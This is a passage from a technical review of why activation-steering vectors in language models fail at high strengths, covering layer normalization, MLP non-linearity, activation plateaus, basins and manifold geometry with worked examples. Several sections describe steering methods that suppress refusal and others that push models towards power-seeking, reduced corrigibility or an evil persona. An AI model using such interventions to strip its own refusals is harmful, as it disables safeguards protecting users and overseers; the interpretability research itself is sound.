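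Vu and Nguyen controlled refusal well in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and general benchmark scores mostly held steady across the full range of rotation angles. But their basic method often produced incoherent text on the two 3B models. Llama 3.2 3B's answers to English prompts, for example, had refusal phrases in various languages scattered through them. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point towards refusal, was much more stable.

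Dang and Ngo blame such failures on changes in the activations' length, or norm. They argue that the formula in Angular Steering fails to preserve it, which pushes activations outside their expected range and makes the strength of steering unpredictable. Their alternative, Selective Steering, uses a standard rotation matrix and applies it only at layers where the averages for harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction. They measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, at every 10 degrees around the circle. Perplexity never crossed their threshold with Selective Steering in any of the eight models, but often did with both versions of Angular Steering.

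Selective Steering works, but its diagnosis that Angular Steering's formula changes the activation's length looks wrong. The formula replaces the activation's part in the plane with another vector of the same length in that plane, which can't change the total length. For example, a part with coordinates 3 and 4 has length 5, and pointing it along the first axis gives coordinates 5 and 0, so its length is still 5. The methods differ in how they use the angle, since Angular Steering moves every activation to the same angle and Selective Steering turns each one by the same amount.

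Their own results suggest that length isn't the cause. On 100 school maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 88% without steering. With each method set to the angle that best suppressed refusals, basic Angular Steering scored 0%, the adaptive version 85% and Selective Steering 88%. All three methods preserve the norm, so the norm can't explain the difference in scores. The methods do differ in which activations and layers they change, and in how far they rotate the activations.

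A simpler way to preserve the norm is to add αv as usual and then shrink the sum back to the original length. The next block wouldn't notice, since its own normalization removes the length anyway. The original content would still have shrunk relative to the concept. Only the influence of later additions would return to normal, so an improvement from this kind of rescaling would be evidence about that problem in particular. (A later section covers experiments that hold the norm or the angle fixed, and one on a model without layer normalization.)

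### What normalization leaves unexplained

Saturation alone can't make the effect of a vector reverse. The share of the new direction rises with r at a rate of

(1 − c²) / (1 + 2cr + r²)^(3/2)

which is positive unless h and v lie on the same line. The next block always receives more of the concept at a higher coefficient, even if the increase is tiny.

A score can still rise and fall if it also depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt and the concept can each contribute up to 3 points to a word's score. At relative strength r, the score is (3 + 3r)/√(1 + r²), which starts at 3, peaks at 4.2 when r = 1, falls to 3.6 at r = 4, and approaches 3 as r increases further. The concept's contribution keeps growing, but the prompt's shrinks towards zero. A behaviour that needs both, such as answering a question in the voice of a pirate, could peak for this reason.

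The same loss of support could explain why the match with the persona in *Belief Dynamics* fell back to 50% at large coefficients, though not why it first rose above 50%.

Normalization also doesn't explain most of the reverse responses that Tan and colleagues found at small coefficients. If the added vector v is at right angles to the activation h and favours the wanted answer, adding a small enough amount of v raises that answer's lead on every question. A vector that overlaps with h can reduce an existing lead, but it can't turn the lead into a deficit just by making h longer.

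Off-target effects are also hard to explain this way. Normalization shrinks everything perpendicular to the added vector by the same factor, so it can weaken an existing preference but can't create a new one. Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, which normalization doesn't explain.

Finally, the original content shrinks too gradually in these formulas to explain a sudden collapse. When v is perpendicular to h, raising α from 4 to 5 reduces the original content by at most a fifth, however long v is. But Herbster and colleagues saw performance drop sharply after slight changes to the coefficient, so something after the normalization must turn a small change in its input into a large change in its output.

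## The view that later layers respond non-linearly

As α grows, layer normalization makes the steering vector's share of a block's input level off, but not fall. An MLP can still switch a response on as its input grows and then switch it off again, and a stack of mildly non-linear blocks can turn a small increase in α into a large change in the output.

### A unit that switches on and off again

A neuron in an MLP adds up its inputs with certain weights, subtracts a threshold and applies the non-linear function, in the simplest case ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Let x be the amount of some concept in the block's input, and let three neurons read x with different thresholds:

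f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

| x | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Between 1 and 2, only the neuron with threshold 1 is active, so f rises. Above 2, the middle term subtracts twice as fast as the first term adds, so f falls. Above 3, the last term brings the slope to zero, and f stays at zero. An MLP learns both its thresholds and its multipliers, here 1, −2 and 1, so a single block can compute f exactly.

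Suppose that x starts at zero and each unit of α adds one to it. A behaviour that depends on f then peaks at α = 2 and disappears by α = 3, even though the block receives more of the concept as α increases. If f affects a behaviour that nobody meant to change, steering changes that behaviour only between α = 1 and α = 3.

The effect also depends on where the input starts. A push of 1 raises the response to its peak for an input at x = 1, but lowers it to zero for an input already at x = 2. The same vector at the same strength can therefore help on one question and hurt on another, as Tan and colleagues found at small coefficients.

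The example proves only that a very small part of a network can produce these failures. Llama and Qwen use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which would round off the corners in the response. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models respond this way along real steering directions.

### Saturation in attention

An attention head scores each position by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the other one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, analyse a form of steering that adds a vector s to the query q. With k(j) for the key at position j and d for the length of the query, the score becomes

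(q + αs) · k(j) / √d = q · k(j) / √d + α s · k(j) / √d

Adding the same amount to every position's attention score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so steering shifts attention only to the extent that s matches some keys better than others.

Suppose an attention head attends to two positions, and the relevant one's attention score is 4 points higher. Each unit of α shifts the difference by 2 points in favour of the other position. As α rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the relevant position gets 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% of the attention. The first unit changes little, the next two make the head copy mostly from the other position, and further steering has almost no effect because the head is saturated. With three positions, the middle one can gain attention and then lose it, as "joyful" did with probability in the earlier example.

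On texts of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a typical head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, more so at higher strengths. Removing the parts of the vector responsible for this shift reduced the damage to reasoning and other abilities by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept more than 95% of the steering effect. This is good evidence that misdirected attention causes much of the damage from query steering.

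The effects of steering the residual stream are harder to separate, because it changes the queries, the keys, the copied content and the MLP inputs together. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Holding every attention weight at its unsteered value weakened the effect by only 8.83% on average. Holding the content that the heads copy at its unsteered value weakened it by 64%, and removing the vector from the MLP inputs weakened it by 45%. The intended effect of a refusal vector therefore seems to depend little on changes in attention weights. These figures are for refusal alone, so changes in attention could still harm other abilities.

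### Why perpendicular vectors can interact

Let F(h) be any quantity that depends on the activation h, such as the log-odds of the wanted answer. For small pushes along two vectors v and w, the second-order expansion is

F(h + αv + βw) ≈ F(h) + α g·v + β g·w + ½α² v·Hv + ½β² w·Hw + αβ v·Hw

Here g is the gradient, which gives the slope of F in every direction, and H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how those slopes change as the activation moves. The last term, called a cross term, appears only when both vectors are present. If the vectors are perpendicular, v·w = 0, but v·Hw can still be nonzero.

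The three-threshold unit gives an extreme case. Suppose its input is the sum of two perpendicular components, both starting at zero. One vector adds 2 to the first component and another adds 2 to the second. Either vector alone raises the unit's output to its peak of 1, but together they give an output of f(4) = 0. Orthogonalizing the vectors can't help, since they are already perpendicular.

*First-Order Steering* (2026) derives the usual practice of summing vectors as a first-order approximation, whose error is small only if the second derivatives are small. These derivatives also matter when a single vector is added at strength α. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of −0.5, the second-order expansion gives a change of α − ¼α², which peaks at α = 2 and returns to zero at α = 4. But this expansion is reliable only for small α, so it can suggest a peak but not locate it.

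Morise applies the same expansion to the chance that a sparse-autoencoder feature is active, and approximates that chance with an S-shaped function of α. The curve bends upwards while the chance is below 50% and downwards above it. As α increases, a push towards several features at once therefore raises this chance at an increasing rate for features that are mostly off and at a decreasing rate for those that are mostly on.

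Curvature in a model's output can come from the softmax as well as from the later layers, so measuring it doesn't prove that the later layers respond non-linearly. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) splits the Hessian of −log p for a target token into two parts. The first comes from the softmax and would remain even if every later layer were linear. The second comes from the curvature of the later layers, and Azizi and colleagues expect it to be smaller in most cases. Measuring the log-odds between two tokens would leave out the softmax's curvature, because the log-odds equal the difference between the tokens' scores.

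Azizi and colleagues also estimated which directions have the strongest curvature in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and removed those directions from difference-of-means vectors. The directions typically accounted for 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length, but removing them improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. A small, very sensitive part of the vector was evidently making the text worse, whichever source of curvature made it sensitive.

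### Activation plateaus

A direct way to look for non-linear responses is to move an activation in small steps and watch the output. Shinkle and Heimersheim did this in October 2025 with GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model from 2019. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token and recorded the activation at that token early in the network. They then moved gradually from one activation to the other, put each intermediate version back into the model, and measured

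distance = ‖y − A‖ / (‖y − A‖ + ‖y − B‖)

where y is the output at that step, and A and B are the outputs for the two original prompts. If the later layers were linear, the distance would rise fairly steadily from 0 to 1.

For some pairs of prompts, the output changed gradually as the activation moved from A to B. For others, the output stayed close to A for much of the way, switched within a few steps, and then stayed close to B. The flat stretches are activation plateaus, regions where moving the activation barely changes the output.

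The plateaus get flatter and the boundary between them sharper with every layer the activation passes through. The effect depends mostly on the number of layers between the change and the measurement, though early layers sharpen the boundary somewhat more than late ones. This gradual sharpening can produce a sudden switch. Suppose each layer turns a position t between 0 and 1 into 3t² − 2t³, a mild S-curve. Starting from 0.4, four layers give 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10. Starting from 0.6, they give 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.8, although each layer shifts either position by less than 0.1. This could be why Herbster and colleagues saw performance drop sharply after a slight change in the coefficient.

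To find out which blocks are responsible, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of one kind of block at their averages over all the steps. With the attention outputs frozen, the curves hardly changed. With the MLP outputs frozen, the plateaus disappeared completely. The MLPs were also most sensitive to changes in their input at the boundary. The softmax in attention could in principle create plateaus by saturating, but in this model it doesn't seem to be what creates them. (A version of the model without layer normalization gives nearly the same curves, and a later section covers that test.)

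The work builds on several studies from 2024. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated real activations of the smallest GPT-2 in random directions and found that the output barely changed until about 40°. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau. By the geometry in the previous section, a perpendicular push needs a relative strength of about 0.84 to turn an activation by 40°. They also found that the model is more sensitive to directions pointing towards other real activations, but Heimersheim has since said that a better baseline, introduced in Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), may explain much of the difference.

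*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports sharper boundaries in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more training. Untrained models gave nearly straight curves, so the plateaus come from training. Prompts with similar meanings often seemed to share a plateau, at least in the smallest model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features lack the plateaus of real ones, even when their statistics are realistic.

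### Attracting basins

If plateaus surround natural activations, steering may work by moving an activation from one plateau to another. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues test this idea in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). They define attracting basins as regions where the next few layers draw neighbouring activations together, relative to the surrounding space.

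To find a basin, they send a whole circle of activations through a block of layers. The circle passes through a real activation x in a chosen direction u, which has length one and is perpendicular to x:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (cos θ · x/‖x‖ + sin θ · u)

They then calculate the speed of the output, which is how far it moves for each small change in the angle θ. Low speed means neighbouring activations end up close together, as in a basin, and a peak in speed marks the barrier between two basins. All the points on the circle have the same length, so the first normalization divides them all by the same number and can't cause the pattern by itself.

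In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many token positions had two basins along the refusal direction, one containing activations from ordinary answers and the other containing activations from refusals. Finlayson and colleagues asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the activation of the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations of most later tokens fell in the refusal basin without steering. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the text itself makes further refusal likely, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the layers hold activations in the basin.

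English, Chinese and Greek also each had a basin in Llama 3.1 8B, and the English basin took up the most space. Activations in the English and Chinese basins mostly led to tokens in the matching language. If steering works by crossing from one basin to another, a fixed coefficient will push some tokens too far and others not far enough. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a separate strength for each token, aiming for the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin.

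They tuned the fixed strength on 1,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, then tested all the methods on another 10,000 Wikipedia tokens and 10,000 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The table shows the percentages of the model's top choices that were Chinese and that were clearly not Chinese. The rest were neutral tokens such as punctuation.

| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | New text: Chinese | New text: not Chinese |
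|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Per token, aimed at the basin | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Per token, best possible | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Aiming at the basin was better than the tuned fixed strength on every measure, and it needed tuning only in the rare cases where it found no basin to aim for. But the gain was modest, only about 9% of what the best possible choice would bring on Wikipedia and about 40% on new text. Some of the gain may also come from leaving some tokens unsteered. When the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, often because the output is already Chinese, the method does not steer the token, while a fixed strength still does.

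The last row of the table is more informative about high coefficients. If a stronger push always made Chinese output more likely, the strongest push would be best for every token, and choosing a strength for each token couldn't improve on it. So some tokens must respond worse to a larger push, unless the methods used different ranges of strength. The table doesn't show whether those tokens overshoot a basin or whether some other output token becomes more likely instead.

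*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a response curve that would fit the picture of basins. A vector for eagerness to use tools made a 35-billion-parameter model perform worse at middle strengths and settle into a stable but different behaviour at high strengths. Vectors for autonomy and deference grew steadily more effective until the output suddenly collapsed. Crossing a barrier between basins might produce either pattern, but a response curve alone can't show that a barrier exists.

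### Correction that favours some directions

Models may have plateaus because they need to correct errors. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), each active feature adds a little unwanted signal along many others. A threshold can remove this signal. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) outputs zero unless its input exceeds 1. Such a mechanism should respond more to a push along one real feature than to an equally large push spread over several.

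In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this difference in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They made difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as wealth, gender and various languages, and made the two directions in each pair perpendicular. They then rotated activations at layer 2 towards a single vector or a mixture of two. For each mixture, they measured the angle at which the change near the end of the network passed a set threshold.

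Let a and b be the amounts of the two directions in the push, each divided by the amount that passes the threshold on its own. The measurements fit the curve

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

With p = 2, this curve is a circle, so only the length of the push matters, not its direction. With a larger p, a push that mixes two directions has to be longer than a push along either one alone. For concept vectors in Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions. It fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the concept vectors away from their original directions. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, so imperfect concept vectors may understate the effect in language models.

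At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a single vector to have the same effect. This difference is a consistent sign that later layers treat concept directions differently, but it's too small to account for most of the losses that Ghasemi and colleagues measured when they combined vectors. The 5% figure also measures how much the activations change, not how much of a trait appears in the text.

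### Layers that counteract the previous layer

Some later layers partly cancel what has just entered the residual stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that successive layers add. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network, where most steering takes place. To check that one layer's contribution was causing the next layer's opposition, they scaled the first layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size. The opposition grew almost in proportion.

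For a small disturbance Δ along certain directions, the next layer adds roughly λΔ, which leaves

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

For the main directions in a layer's output, λ clustered around −1, where the next layer removes the disturbance entirely, and around 0.5, where it amplifies the disturbance by half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several possible features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, though they didn't test this directly.

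This kind of correction would weaken steering but can't explain why the effect rises and then falls. If later layers respond to an added αv by adding λαv, the total is (1 + λ)αv. With λ = −0.8, a coefficient of 5 has the effect of 1, but doubling the coefficient still doubles the effect. If λ is below −1, the effect has the wrong sign at every strength. For the effect to peak, the correction must grow faster than the disturbance. If the next layer removed 0.1α², the remainder α − 0.1α² would peak at α = 5 and reach zero at α = 10. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction began to weaken once they amplified a layer's contribution beyond double, which is closer to the opposite. They suggest that this may be why steering often needs very large coefficients to work at all.

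Some vectors have the wrong sign at every strength. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found them in attention heads of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These vectors were good at distinguishing texts with a concept from texts without it, yet adding them suppressed the concept, and later heads responded as though it were less present. The effect was roughly monotonic over the coefficients that kept the text intact, so reversing the vector's sign could fix it. Reversing the sign would not fix a response that peaks.

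Correction between layers and activation plateaus also seem to be separate phenomena. Patrawala and colleagues found no correction in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, but Janiak and colleagues saw plateaus in both families. Gemma does have the correction, but Janiak and colleagues did not find plateaus in it, though they found them in every other model they tested. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

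### Other explanations for plateaus

Any network trained to sort inputs into categories may develop flat regions with sharp edges, and a language model does this kind of sorting when it picks one of many tokens at each step. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien, 2023) found that training a classifier stretches the space around the boundaries between its classes. Plateaus could be the unstretched areas between those boundaries, with no error-correction mechanism involved. Heimersheim and Mendel warned early on that their plateau result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also say that plateaus could reflect a general robustness to small changes. Under any of these explanations, the later layers would still respond non-linearly, but it would be harder to predict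 which steering vectors cause problems.

A sudden change in behaviour doesn't always require non-linear layers, because the softmax can turn a steady change in log-odds into a sharp change in probability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that the log-odds rise linearly with the steering coefficient. If each unit of the coefficient adds 4 to the log-odds, a single unit can raise the probability from 12% to 88%. Plateau experiments that compare late activations or raw output scores avoid this problem because they measure the model before the softmax.

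Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the test that identified the MLPs as the source of plateaus used a much smaller, older model. To isolate the MLPs, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the preceding text in some experiments, keeping only the marker that opens a document. In normal use, attention brings in information from the whole conversation, which might move the barriers or keep an activation from crossing them. Norm measurements with the full context looked similar, which is some reassurance.

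Crossing a single plateau boundary also makes the steering effect rise but not fall, since the output switches from A to B and stays there. For the effect to disappear again, a stronger push has to cross a second boundary or reach a region with no useful basin. The plateau experiments mostly stop at the second prompt's activation, but steering can push the activation further in the same direction. The experiments therefore don't establish what happens beyond that point, or whether a curved path would avoid it.

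## The view that a straight path leaves the region of natural activations

With a large enough coefficient, steering moves an activation to places where no ordinary text would put it. Many researchers blame the failures at high strength on this. Their argument has four premises:

1. Natural activations fill only a thin and often curved region of the activation space, which the literature usually calls the activation manifold.
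2. Adding αv moves an activation along a straight line.
3. Far enough along, the line leaves the region.
4. Training never showed the later layers anything outside the region, so nothing has shaped how they respond there.

If all four hold, the output should become less predictable, and probably worse, as α grows.

The second premise is true by definition. The third holds for any region of limited size, though an activation can move far along the vector before leaving a region that is long and flat in that direction. (Adding the vector also lengthens the activation, which can also take it out of the region, but normalization removes the extra length from the next block's input.) The fourth is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of training leaves the model's response undetermined, not necessarily bad. The first has to be tested by measurement, and the clearest evidence comes from concepts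 with a natural order.

### A circle of days

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each day of the week. The seven averages lay around a loop in calendar order, as earlier researchers had found.

Suppose the loop is a circle of radius 1 with the days evenly spaced around it. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the centre. That midpoint is 0.81 from the nearest days (Tuesday and Wednesday) and 1.22 from the farthest (Saturday). The centre is equally far from all seven days and represents none of them.

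Suppose a model scores each day as 5 times the dot product of the activation with that day's point. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday each get 48% of the probability. Halfway along the straight line, they each get 29%, and the other five days share the remaining 42%. The scores are linear everywhere, and the answer on the straight line is vague only because the activation there contains little information about the day. So a straight path can spoil the output even if the fourth premise is false.

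On a circle, a fixed vector can also push an activation the wrong way. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90. A "one day later" vector made from Monday and Tuesday would move a Thursday activation back towards Wednesday, even at a small coefficient. Curvature could therefore produce the reverse responses that Tan and colleagues found, but layer normalization mostly can't.

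### Curved and straight paths in a real model

Wurgaft and colleagues used four tasks: questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, similar questions about months and letters, and sums about people's ages. They took activations at layer 28 of 32 and reduced them to their 64 main directions of variation. They averaged the activations that shared a correct answer and fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. They fitted a second curve in the same way to the output probabilities the model produces naturally.

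They then moved from one average to another, say from Tuesday's to Friday's, along both the curve and the straight line. At each of 50 points on the way, they replaced the model's activation with that point and recorded the output, averaging over 16 prompts. Probability passed smoothly from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the paper calls teleportation. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

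The first two columns of numbers below give the distance between the steered outputs and the curve of natural outputs, summed along the path. The last two columns come from a test in the opposite direction. The researchers chose a path through natural outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how well those activations followed the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

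| Task | Distance, curved path | Distance, straight path | Match, path found from outputs | Match, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Outputs along the straight path were nearly three times as far from natural outputs. The reverse search makes it less likely that the curve is an artefact of the fitting, though the match for ages is weak. Wurgaft and colleagues also found jumps along straight paths when the model had learned a five-by-five grid of words from its prompt. In a small video model of a car in a valley, the straight path produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

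This is good evidence that stopping between two natural activations can produce odd outputs, but it is less direct evidence about ordinary steering. Both paths end at a natural activation, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation and the coefficient sets how far they move. The answers were single tokens with a known order, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave concepts such as refusal and flattery to later work. Few layers remain after layer 28, so the odd outputs may come more from the vagueness in the circle example than from later layers receiving unfamiliar activations.

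### The right mean with the wrong spread

Moving activations along a straight path can also produce the intended change while altering something else. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The model has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read the whole distribution from the output.

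Sarfati and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations for lists with a mean of 300 and lists with a mean of 700, all with a standard deviation of 100. Adding half of this vector to a last-layer activation for 300 should give a mean of 500. When the mean reached 500, however, the spread had grown much too large. When they instead moved the activations along a fitted curve, the mean shifted and the spread stayed close to 100.

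A straight path doesn't have to cause this failure. If the model's log-probabilities exactly followed a normal distribution, averaging those for 300 and 700 would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The extra spread must come from how this model's log-probabilities differ from that ideal, perhaps far from the mean, where the true probabilities are tiny. Later blocks can't have caused it by mishandling an unusual input, because no blocks follow the last layer.

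The unsteered model can also produce a wide spread. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path may therefore have led to a different natural state of greater uncertainty without leaving the region of natural activations. Either way, the wider spread is an off-target effect for someone who wanted to change only the mean.

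Sarfati and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers to tell neighbouring means apart. A classifier trained on means of 300 and 350 worked on nearby means but got worse on more distant ones, so the direction that corresponds to a higher mean changes along the curve.

### Local directions

Behaviours such as power-seeking don't fall on an obvious circle or number line. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for curvature in how two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, represent them. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, they clustered the activations without the trait and computed a difference-of-means vector for each cluster. These vectors lay well away from the global vector and formed their own groups. A global vector averages over such local directions, so it may not match any of them well.

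Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and rebuild them, then divided the length of the shortest route through the learned region by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often far from 1, which they take as evidence against a flat geometry. But they measured the straight line in the compressed coordinates, which may be scaled differently from the activations. If the network had shrunk every coordinate threefold, a flat region would give a ratio of 3, so the cluster vectors are better evidence.

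Their steering method maps each activation into a space that includes products of its coordinates, takes a fixed step there and maps the result back. It then restores whatever part of the original activation the mapping lost. The direction and size of the resulting change therefore depend on the original activation. On artificial data, the method did about as well as a straight push when the region of natural activations was nearly flat, and stayed much closer to that region when it was highly curved.

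The results on language models were mixed. Across eight traits and two models, the curved method had the larger effect in ten comparisons and the straight one in five, with one tie. For power-seeking on Llama, the curved method raised the chance of the matching answer by 47 points, against 16 for the straight one. But for rudeness on the same model, the straight vector raised the judge's score by 85.7 points and the curved method by only 26.1. On Phi, the straight vector never moved a multiple-choice behaviour by more than 3 points, while the curved method moved corrigibility by 93. A gap that large may be due to the straight method's settings as much as to the geometry. If curvature were the main obstacle to steering, following it should help more reliably.

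### A curve fitted to the decline

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to the response curve in *Why Steering Works*. For each question, they prepared two answers, one with the target concept and one with its opposite. They define preference as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and utility as the log-odds that the model produces either answer rather than something else. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference rose in a nearly straight line at small coefficients, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell in both directions.

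To explain this, they assume that activations lie near a thin region, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the farther it is from that region. They call this reliability validity, and for positive coefficients they write it as

D(α) = (1 + (α − a)² / L)^(−p)

preference = (kα + c) D(α) + b

utility = c′ D(α) + b′

Here a is the coefficient at which the line meets the region, L sets how quickly validity decays, and p sets the shape of the tail. Negative coefficients have their own values of a, L and p. The fits are close, with R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings.

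A close fit shows that the decline is smooth and that one family of curves can describe it for many vectors. Xu and colleagues never measured distance from the region, so the fit doesn't show that this distance causes the decline. They chose a, L and p to make the curves match. Counting both sides, the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, which makes a rise followed by a bend fairly easy to match.

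A good fit isn't evidence for departure from natural activations over layer normalization, because the formula for the first contains the formula for the second as a special case. Setting a to 0, p to ½ and L to (‖h‖/‖v‖)² gives D(α) = 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the relative strength. This is exactly the share of the original content that remains after layer normalization when v is at right angles to h. A better test would measure how far each steered activation is from its natural neighbours and check whether utility changes with that distance when relative strength stays fixed.

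Utility as defined here is also an imperfect measure of quality. It is the combined probability of two prepared answers, so it falls if the model starts writing a third answer that is just as good.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

In a sense, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove the third premise in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They show that the probability of any prompt producing exactly the same activation as a steered one is zero. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list them all, and each produces a single activation at a given position. The natural activations are therefore a list of points in a continuous space, and a vector picked at random would almost surely match none of them.

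Steering vectors aren't random, since researchers compute them from the model's own activations, and most of the work in the proof goes into ruling out a systematic coincidence. It needs several assumptions:

- The MLP's non-linear function is very smooth (real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point). GELU, a common choice, qualifies, and ReLU doesn't.
- The weights started as random draws from a continuous distribution and then went through a finite number of training steps.
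- A difference-of-means vector uses at least two examples on each side.

Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector built to force a match at one token. The steered activation then almost surely differs at the next token.

The result depends entirely on exact equality, so it doesn't rule out near matches. Similarly, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The proof applies to both α = 0.001 and α = 100, so it can't explain why the first is harmless and the second ruins the text. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. They also leave open the effect of rounding, which matters because computers store activations with limited precision, so two different activations can round to the same value.

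Their experiments are more informative about distance. On three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they searched for the tokens whose natural activations were closest to the steered ones. These were usually the tokens of the original prompt, even at high coefficients. Steering towards an evil persona moved the activations away from the original prompt without bringing them closer to those of any other prompt the search considered. The search assumed a prompt of the same length and went through it one token at a time, so it would have missed a match with a longer text.

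### Harmless and harmful departures

The obvious objection to this view is that an activation no text can produce doesn't necessarily do harm. Every steered activation is of this kind, including those from mild steering that works well, so leaving the region of natural activations can't be what separates success from failure.

Defenders can answer that the harm depends on how far an activation moves from the region. On this reading, the region has some thickness and later layers tolerate small departures, as they would if natural activations sit in basins that draw nearby activations in. Moving a steered activation back towards the region should then help. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) follows this idea by training a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on activations and using it to keep steered activations natural. It attributes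 corrupted activations and less fluent text to methods that assume linearity.

Another view is that the direction of the departure matters, whatever its size. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a departure harmless when it doesn't affect later computation, for example because the next matrix maps it to zero. The paper calls a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that natural activations leave inactive in that context.

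They construct a small network in which a difference of means does both. Examples of class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and examples of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One of the units in the next layer computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four natural activations. Adding the vector to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output rises to 0.5. The network now answers A, as intended, but only because of a unit that no natural example ever activates. For the second B example, the same vector also produces the answer A, this time through a unit that real A examples use.

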